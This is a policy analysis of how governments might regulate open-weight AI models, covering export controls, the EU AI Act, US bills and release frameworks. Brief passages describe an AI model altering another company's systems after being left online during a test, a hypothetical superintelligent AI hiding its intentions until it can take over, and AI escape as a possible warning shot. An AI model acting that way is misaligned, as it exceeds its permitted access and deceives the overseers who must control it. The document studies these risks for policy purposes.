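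The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those trained abroad on American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

The exemptions in that rule meant that one company's publication could weaken controls on other companies' models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that had used the most. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that level would have become exempt.

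Congress or the Commerce Department could end the export-control exemption for published weights, but the change would be hard to enforce. Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Constitutional law is another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

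Opponents of controls often cite encryption. The United States restricted exports of encryption software until the Clinton administration loosened the rules in 1996. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a later verdict that there was "little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". But a small team could write good encryption software, so foreigners had other sources, whereas very few companies can train a frontier model. The encryption controls are therefore good evidence against trying to control copies of something already public, but weaker evidence against controlling a first release.

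### Export controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than files, because someone has to manufacture and ship each one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies lost lawful access to the most advanced chips as American rules tightened in the early 2020s, and began renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and other neighbouring countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department started considering sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

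In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the rental route with a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, counted across linked data centres (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

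The rule makes customer checks hard to avoid, because an exporter has to assume it is breaking the rule if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of these restrictions. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have expanded its powers.

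The limit is low for training a model but very high for running one. At 40% of their maximum speed, a reasonable assumption for training, 750 H100 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer restricted to that many chips could not train a model requiring that much computation in any useful time. The gang's eight chips are about 1% of the limit, and the gang is not a company headquartered in China. A limit low enough to affect it would cover almost every business that runs its own large model.

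Chip controls can therefore slow the next Chinese open models but don't affect those already published. Developers can reduce the effect by using Chinese or smuggled chips, distilling other models, or training an existing model further, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3. Further training usually needs far less computing power than starting again. If the controls still slow development, open models will take longer to match closed ones and defenders will have a longer head start. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to measure its effect.

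### A ban on using Chinese models

Tech Policy Press reported that in 2026 some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Amodei opposes one possible restriction, a ban on American businesses using the Chinese models.

Such a ban would have some benefits. American companies would depend less on suppliers that Beijing could order to stop publishing, and a hidden flaw in a Chinese model would affect fewer American products. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. This is a serious concern because, according to National Law Review, about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese developers would also lose the American customers of their paid services, but they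 would lose little direct revenue from companies that download the weights for free.

The government could enforce a ban on Chinese models against large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, and against the cloud companies that serve smaller ones. It would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on China's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base. An American company that used either might break the law without dealing with a Chinese supplier.

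A ban would hardly affect criminals. The gang in the hospital case already risks prison for extortion, so an extra penalty for using a banned model would not deter it. It is not an American business, and nobody audits its servers in Malaysia. If the government also made Hugging Face delete every Chinese model, the gang could get one from a Chinese site or a file-sharing network.

The ban would, however, restrict defenders too. Under it, Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. If the government also restricted American open models, foreign users would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones, because most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train their own models, as Just Security argues.

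A narrower rule could keep Chinese models out of military systems and power grid controls, where a hidden flaw would do the most damage, and leave other businesses free to use them. This would give the government much of the security benefit of a full ban with far less disruption, but it would do no more than a full ban to stop criminals from misusing the models.

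## Rules that apply before publication

Until a company publishes a model's weights, it holds every copy, so a government that wants tests, changes or a delay has to deal only with that company. After publication, the government may have to deal with thousands of people whose names it doesn't know.

Waiting is also most useful before release. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability nobody has found, and that six months of ordinary use would reveal it. If the developer keeps the model closed for that time and the danger appears, it can tighten its filters and decide not to publish. If nothing appears, it can publish then, and users have waited six months. A developer that publishes on the first day can do very little with what it learns later. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues against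 holding open models back, accepts that they may be impossible to withdraw if people discover a danger only after release.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Account bans and filters reduce some of the risk from a closed model, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards from an open model and share the result with people who could not have removed them themselves.

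In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to set criteria for which models need testing before an open-weight release. At the end of 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights, though both have weaker rules or programmes that apply around the time of release.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, partially exempts open models. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. A developer is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights and architecture public. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model.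 Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, which would probably disqualify that model from the exemption.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models for reasons such as their capabilities or number of users. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing weights can partly replace technical documents, because outsiders can inspect the model. But it doesn't show whether the model can help make a virus, and it makes any danger harder to contain, so there is little reason to excuse open developers from testing.

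The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code acknowledges developers can hardly monitor open models after release. The code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling an open model would do little more than remove its download page, so the Commission's best chance to influence one comes earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks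 of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends, but the Act does not require the developer to wait for an answer.

### What the computing thresholds leave out

California and New York also use training computation to decide which models to cover, but their threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. Amazon's Ergo uses about 55 billion of its weights at a time, so a model of that design would reach the EU's threshold after about 30 trillion tokens and the American one after about 300 trillion. Developers that disclose their token counts have usually reported tens of trillions. Later training by trial and error adds to the computation, but an efficient open model could be close to the frontier and still fall outside the American laws.

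Computation is also a poor measure of danger. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A model like Ergo trained on 40 trillion tokens would have used about a third as much and would be far more capable. The EU can correct for this by naming a model individually. California's law gives no equivalent power, although it requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions.

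California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the law defines as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Nobody has to approve the plan, and the state cannot stop a release because of what the risk assessments find. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

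Under California's law, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. A developer can therefore excuse its model's output by pointing to a textbook, but not to last year's open model. For information at least, this avoids the moving baseline that makes marginal risk so hard to regulate. The law compares each release with a world without AI models, so the total increase in risk counts even when each release adds only a little.

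### The American testing programme

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing or publishing models. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

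The order never mentions open weights, and its procedure suits them badly. According to Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing, repairing a serious flaw and getting users to update takes about two months. After the government's 30 days, a closed developer can give defenders a period of limited access. If an open developer published on day 31, criminals could have the model before many users had installed the repairs. The tests cover only hacking, not biology.

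On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the programme's framework, but it did not publish the document or the test measures, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, officials told American companies in a closed meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption seems to cover American open models too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes it as applying to open models in general. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber skills, but that officials might review open models later if their abilities improved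 sharply.

The accounts from Xinhua and The Straits Times rely on unnamed sources, and the White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said on the record that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His remarks are consistent with the reports but do not confirm them.

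The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models, since Chinese companies were unlikely to submit unreleased models to the NSA voluntarily anyway. It matters more for American models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a test, an outside company mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the new version from the testing that the old one needed because its weights will be published.

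He is right, because the NSA's threshold already excludes from the programme any model too weak to be dangerous. An exemption for open weights therefore affects only models above that threshold, which most need a test before release.

### China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models but mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. The measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so Z.ai must follow them when it runs a chatbot for Chinese users, but they don't clearly apply when it only posts model weights for foreigners to download.

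China also has non-binding guidance from TC260, a standards body. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers work with open-source communities to strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, state which uses they prohibit, and clarify who is responsible for security. This suits open releases better. The commerce ministry's October draft on technology exports could give Beijing stronger power over releases if publishing a model counts as exporting it.

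### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December as part of a larger bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

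The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes no exemption for open weights. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model before or when deploying it. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a risk plan and a yearly independent audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it.

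This makes sense for closed models, because large companies usually have the most users. It works less well for open models, because a start-up with little revenue could publish a very capable one without any outside verification, and the harm done with downloaded copies wouldn't depend on the company's size.

The Commerce Department would also gain the power to suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable if the department made a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Suspending an open model would do little unless the order came before release. The department would therefore have to find a risk "imminent" while the model was still on the developer's servers, perhaps months before anyone could misuse it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the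 bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. This change seems essential for open-weight models.

The definition of a safety incident also needs revision. In California, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that condition. If a developer publishes under a licence that allows any change, no user's modification is unauthorised, so there is nothing to report. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, each of the thousands of altered copies might be an incident. A developer could therefore reduce its reporting duties by choosing the more permissive licence, which the sponsors surely don't intend.

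The bill would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks, and its sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. It would also make the emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, as it arguably did with Claude Fable 5.

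Another proposal would make CAISI testing mandatory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under that plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer of a closed model can still use a test result that arrives two weeks late to repair its filters, but for an open model the result would come too late to use because the weights would already be public.

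### Why a shutdown duty exempts open models or forbids them

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

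The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company only if it operates a model or a system that includes it, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Developing the model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that only posts weights on a website operates no service and earns nothing directly, so it would be exempt. One that also sells access to its open model could be covered, but it would comply by being able to switch off its own servers.

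The department would have to update these definitions every year and take into account how developers make weights available. If it extended the shutdown duty to every copy of a model, developers could comply only by never publishing the weights, because they can't shut down a file on a stranger's computer. A duty limited to servers the developer controls would not affect downloaded copies. California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. After open-source developers objected, the bill's author limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

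Lawmakers could instead require large hosting companies to be able to shut down any open model they run. The bill may already do this for hosts that earn enough from a single model. This would be useful, but it wouldn't affect a gang with its own server. If Congress wants some models never to run beyond anyone's control, it would do better to state which ones developers may not publish, and on what evidence, than to ban them indirectly through a duty nobody can meet.

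### Proposals for deciding what to release

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to make that decision. The oldest in the table comes from Marks's *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), and the newest is the framework Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* is unusual in aiming to get more open models released. The table also includes a simpler variant of Marks's idea, a fixed-length waiting period.

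| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | Left open: the developer, the government or a third party | Tests of the new harms the model could cause after fine-tuning and with outside tools | No release until society has defences, however long that takes |
| Fixed waiting period | The law sets the length | None needed; defenders use the closed model while they wait | There is no test, so release follows when the period ends |
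| Özcan and colleagues | The developer, using standards from bodies such as AISI | Tests against specific threats and a reasoned case that release is safe | Access only for vetted researchers or inside a controlled environment |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Hostile retraining, comparison with existing tools, and society's ability to cope | Staged or restricted release at medium risk, suspension at high risk |
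| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | A risk evaluation of each model | The weights presumably stay private |

Marks took the idea from computer security. When Google's researchers found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that files are genuine, they announced the problem, gave everyone 90 days to stop using the method, and then published the details. Under Marks's protocol, testers would look for new harms that an open release would make possible, tell the people affected, and help them prepare. If a model could write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, someone would have to provide a free tool that reliably detected them before the model was released. Developers could release a harmless model immediately, but could never release one with a dangerous skill that nobody could defend against.

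The weakness is that Marks sets no deadline. In computer security, the 90-day limit pushes companies to fix flaws, because the details come out whether or not they have done so. Under Marks's protocol, a company that did nothing could hold up a release for years, and Marks suggests fining companies that stall. A reader of the post objected that the list of possible new harms is endless, so no tester could declare a model safe and the protocol would amount to a ban. Marks concedes that this might happen if AI becomes dangerous quickly, and is only about 50% confident in the whole proposal.

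A fixed waiting period would remove the deadlock. Everyone would know the release date, and defenders could use the model through the developer's service until then. A waiting period suits software flaws much better than biological dangers. A sensible rule could therefore set a fixed wait for models that are dangerous only to software, and require developers to remove dangerous biological capabilities before releasing any model.

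Özcan and colleagues want more choices than fully open or closed release. Most models could stay fully open. For the most capable ones, developers could let approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank approves the scientists who use its medical records. Developers could instead let approved researchers experiment without receiving the weights, which is safer because researchers can leak them, as happened with the first LLaMA model. SmarterX reports that the American company Thinking Machines has similarly proposed releasing its own models in stages, from a monitored service to full release, with each step depending on the evidence.

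The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed. Under it, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could do with it, and how well society could cope. A release is unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can cope with. The framework gives no formula for adding them up, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It also leaves the decision to the developer, which usually wants to publish.

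Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any important change in training or in the tools a model can use. Retesting would have caught the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model. They also recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and only light checks for those well below it. The light checks are risky because, if closed models keep improving, a model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3 will be well below the frontier in a year or two but just as dangerous to a hospital with old software. The framework's absolute "red lines" would have to make up for the light checks, and a developer that hasn't tested properly may not notice that its model has crossed one.

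The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting that protection only if the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators have passed each one. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

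Independent evaluation is a real strength of this plan. However, unlike most developers of open models, a laboratory that fears competitors will copy its published model might prefer to fail the safety test, because it could then keep the weights private. Congress could make the antitrust protection conditional on release, so that a laboratory whose model failed would have to fix it or publish a safer one to qualify.

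### When a developer elsewhere ignores the rule

All these proposals assume that someone can make the developer comply. Suppose an American company is ready to publish a model in January, and a Chinese company will publish an equally capable one in April. If an American rule delays the first release until July, defenders gain only three months, because criminals can download the Chinese model in April. The time gained is the delay or the wait for the next comparable model outside the rule, whichever is shorter. If such a model is already available, the rule gains no time.

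An American pre-publication rule would usually achieve very little at present. Amazon's Ergo came out much further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so delaying it by six months would hardly have affected what an attacker could download. The rule would become much more valuable if an American company took the lead in open models again, as Meta might with Muse Spark.

The EU has tried to solve the problem by applying its law to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model for direct download counts as putting it on the market. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the Commission power over companies that have European customers to lose, but a start-up with no business in Europe could ignore a fine.

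MacCarthy wants the United States to use access to its market in a similar way. If every model, foreign or domestic, had to meet American safety rules before anyone could sell or host it there, American negotiators would have something to offer China in talks on AI safety. He argues that exempting open models gives up this bargaining power and gets nothing in return. The threat would give negotiators some leverage, because Chinese developers want American customers for their paid services. But Beijing may care more about spreading Chinese models abroad than about that income, and it would probably not accept tests run by the NSA. His suggestion to start with narrow, technical dangers that both governments fear is more persuasive, and he notes that they already cooperate against online scams and networks that share child abuse images.

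Even without any agreement, governments can test foreign models and warn defenders about them. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and released the files 11 days later. Governments get this time only because developers choose to leave it. It is too short for most repairs, but long enough to tell hospitals and software companies which kinds of attack to expect.

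A rule that covers only some developers can still help against ordinary hacking if it delays the best open model by a few months. It may achieve almost nothing against biological weapons, because a single release by a developer outside the rule would be enough to defeat it. An agreement with China would therefore be most valuable for biology. An agreement limited to biology would also be easier to reach than a general treaty on open models, since it would bind only the few companies able to train a model that could help someone make biological weapons, and it could leave their other releases unrestricted.

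## The argument that early misuse would bring better regulation

A government can impose tests or delays before publication only if enough people support them, and in the summer of 2026 hundreds of American companies were campaigning against them. Some people who expect open models to do serious damage think it is a mistake to fight those companies now. The blogger Scott Alexander, who considers himself an AI safety advocate, argued this in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He thinks open weights "probably won't be long-term sustainable", but he would rather let events show this than push for a ban.

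### The five premises

Alexander writes informally. Set out step by step, his reasoning has five premises:

1. A campaign to restrict open weights before they do serious harm would fail, and it would use up political support that AI safety advocates need for other causes.
2. Dangerous capability grows by degrees, so the first harms will be limited.
3. People will notice those harms and trace them to open models.
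4. Governments act forcefully once harm has happened.
5. They will act before open models can cause a catastrophe, and their action will work.

He concludes that advocates should say publicly what they expect to happen, take no action against open weights, and leave the rest to governments after the first harm.

He explicitly states the premise about campaigning, writing that supporters of open weights are strong and sure they are right, and that fighting them would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". He is also explicit about how governments behave, citing 9/11, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as signs that the public resents preparing for a disaster and then demands action once one begins. The claim that capability grows gradually appears only in his discussion of biology. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it 1,000 times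 as effective, and the smaller increase might mean two deaths from an anthrax mailing instead of one.

Alexander's argument assumes, without saying so, that someone will trace the harm to an open model. He predicts that the government will panic as soon as someone kills two people with AI-assisted anthrax. Investigators would first have to discover that the killer had used AI, and then that the model was open, even though the killer might have destroyed the computer it ran on.

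He also states only half of the last premise. He is confident that the government will act long before the internet collapses, but he does not explain how a ban would work against copies that people already have. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) raises this problem, arguing that better safeguards on new models do nothing to old ones and that biological knowledge that is deadly now will be just as deadly in 2035.

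How much these later premises matter depends on the first. If a campaign against open weights is bound to fail, advocates have a good reason not to start one, even if no useful warning comes. But if it might succeed, Alexander has to show that waiting would be better than prevention, which is much harder than showing that the world would survive waiting.

### When Alexander would act early

Because early action loses so much support, Alexander would take it "only when waiting until the first foreshock would be too late". A foreshock is a small earthquake that comes before a large one. Alexander uses the word for what others call a warning shot, a limited harm that shows a larger danger is coming.

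A takeover by a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, passes this test for early action. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win in a single attack. Alexander compares it to Japan before Pearl Harbor, except that the AI would not misjudge its chances. Researchers might also need years to learn how to make such a system safe, so starting after the first sign of trouble could be too late.

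Criminal hacking fails the test, so he would wait. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day. If open models made hacking much worse, he expects billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits against companies with poor security, and then a panic in which the government bans open weights. The government would have plenty of time to act between the first large losses and anything like the end of the internet.

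He finds bioterrorism more frightening but treats it the same way. The attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero, and the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale up to mass killing. He admits there is a strong counterargument, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one after AI doubles their effect and before it multiplies that effect by 1,000.

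He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that even if it does not, the hacking will get people's attention. The second answer works only if the government responds to hacking with something broad enough to cover biology, such as the general ban he predicts, rather than something narrow like more money for hospital computer security.

Alexander thinks the danger of takeover justifies early action, but he does not think it justifies early restrictions on open weights. Nobody yet knows how to make even closed models reliably share human aims, so open developers are not undermining a solution that others have found. If the closed developers find one, he expects their models to stay about six months ahead, which would give them time to warn people and prepare. He also says that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it. That is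 too strong, because another large laboratory could afford the kind of further training that produced GLM-5.3, even if few downloaders could.

### Waiting for harm, welcoming it and causing it

Alexander would make no special effort to prevent harm from open weights. Someone else might welcome the release of dangerous models because they expect the harm to lead governments to regulate. A third person might release a model in order to cause that harm.

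If defenders stopped every attack, Alexander would be delighted. He thinks people who own their AI will be freer than people who rent it from a few companies, and that supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong. The person who welcomed the release for its lessons would lose that reason for supporting it, and the person who wanted to cause harm would look for a stronger model.

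Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the view that early incidents would be welcome in an online exchange about AI control, the study of how to stop an AI from doing damage even if it has harmful aims. He was replying to someone who seemed to think that control could backfire by preventing incidents that people would learn from, such as an AI escaping from its developer. Greenblatt asked whether that person would also want developers to publish the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that can act by itself and acquire money and power, up to the level of automating whole fields of research. He suggested that anyone who hopes an escape would alert people to the danger should find publishing the weights even better.

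He considered the view coherent. On this view, open AGI would cause havoc, which would lead the world to handle AI more reasonably, and publication would also make AI development more transparent and help safety research. But he thought that the expected number of deaths was very high, and that losses on this scale would probably make an AI takeover more likely by weakening humanity.

Greenblatt also doubted that people could still act on the lesson, since the harm might persuade the public to accept a slowdown when one was no longer practical. While only a few companies have an AI that can do AI research, governments can slow progress by restraining those companies. Once anyone can download such an AI, anyone with enough computing power can continue the research.

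Today's open models are not capable enough for this objection to apply. Even with AGI, governments could try to control the large data centres that AI research needs, so a slowdown might be very hard but not impossible. But anyone who welcomes releases because early misuse would lead to better regulation has to say at what level of capability releases should stop, and has to expect the misuse to prompt that regulation before models reach that level.

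A more persuasive version of the welcoming view is that regular open releases would show the public each new danger while it was still fairly small. A closed model's ability to do harm can grow inside a company without outsiders noticing, whereas thousands of people will try to misuse an open model as soon as it appears. However, OpenAI's closed models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which Alexander himself treats as a warning. AISI and CAISI also learn what open models can do by testing them, without any victims.

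Such tests may not be enough to change policy. In *AI #179 Part 2*, a July 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that smaller disasters caused by human misuse would probably come before a complete loss of control. But he doubts that governments will respond seriously until something catastrophic happens or "people get hurt for real", and the weak reaction to the Hugging Face attack made him more pessimistic. Alexander had cited the same attack as evidence that people react strongly once a danger is evident.

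Other supporters of open weights accept some misuse without expecting anyone to learn from it. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and author Naam (2026) writes that every technology has caused damage and argues that the proposed remedies risk totalitarianism or a concentration of power. He accepts the damage as part of spreading AI widely. Proof that governments learn badly from disasters would therefore weaken Alexander's case but not Naam's. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

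### Whether the choice is between a ban and waiting

There is good evidence that an early ban would meet fierce resistance. By 3 August, the companies behind the July letter came from venture capital, investment management and the defence industry as well as technology, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. The White House has reportedly left open models out of even its voluntary testing programme.

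Alexander predicts that a campaign for a ban would fail if it came before any serious harm. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that a ban would do little even if it passed, because most of the laboratories publishing the strongest open weights are outside the US government's reach. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter.

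But the American government sometimes acts before any harm occurs. In June it forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 three days after release because of a reported weakness, not an attack. Axios reported in July that the administration had weighed action against open models too, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Officials who want such measures are thinking largely about competition with China, and they do not need AI safety advocates to use any political influence on their behalf. An early restriction is therefore more likely than Alexander suggests, though one designed to hurt Chinese competitors might do little about crime.

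American politics has also changed since Alexander wrote. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Voters who are unhappy about AI may also be thinking of their jobs rather than of downloadable weights. Still, early action, which Alexander called "doomed", looks less certain to fail in 2027 than it did in August.

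Advocates could also ask for alternatives to a ban, such as the mandatory tests for open and closed models that Dario Amodei proposed in his July post for Anthropic. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Fortune (2026) reported that he argued in August that good rules could deal with the dangers of AI and limit the power of companies like his own while leaving room for open weights.

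On 30 November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible law based on five principles, including testing and auditing. The government could block a model that failed independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A testing rule would attract some of the same opposition as a ban. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* acknowledges that Amodei is not asking for a ban, but accuses Anthropic of a "campaign against open-weight AI" and lists mandatory testing among measures that could significantly restrict open models. Mowshowitz describes a similar reaction to the FRONTIER Act. The first analysis of the bill he saw accepted that it would not kill open source, but condemned it because a regulator could later change the thresholds.

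These attacks weaken Alexander's case for restraint. Anthropic said plainly that it had never advocated a ban, and critics still accused it of campaigning against open weights. Other advocates may preserve less goodwill by keeping quiet than he hopes.

Testing has supporters that a ban lacks. In remarks Mowshowitz reproduces, Sam Altman told reporters in Washington that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, though he added that the "right version matters a lot". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which signed the July letter, and he seems unlikely to be as open to a ban on open weights.

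Opponents are right that a serious testing rule would restrict some open models. If failing the test blocks publication, the rule bans the models that fail. As Mowshowitz argues, no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also let people publish any open model they like. Alexander wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. GLM-5.3's weights came out that same month, and Anthropic's tests suggest the model already had such skills. Every leading open model might fail a strict test of hacking ability.

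The rule would still differ from a ban on all open-weight models. Developers could publish weaker models, and a developer whose model failed could remove the dangerous ability and try again. Closed developers would have to pass the same test. But Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree, as it would for a ban.

Alexander says his view should not stop advocates from supporting "otherwise-good policies" that happen to damage open weights, as long as they admit the damage. A testing rule for all powerful models fits that description. His first premise is therefore a reasonable argument against a campaign aimed at open weights, but it gives no reason to exempt open models from a general testing law.

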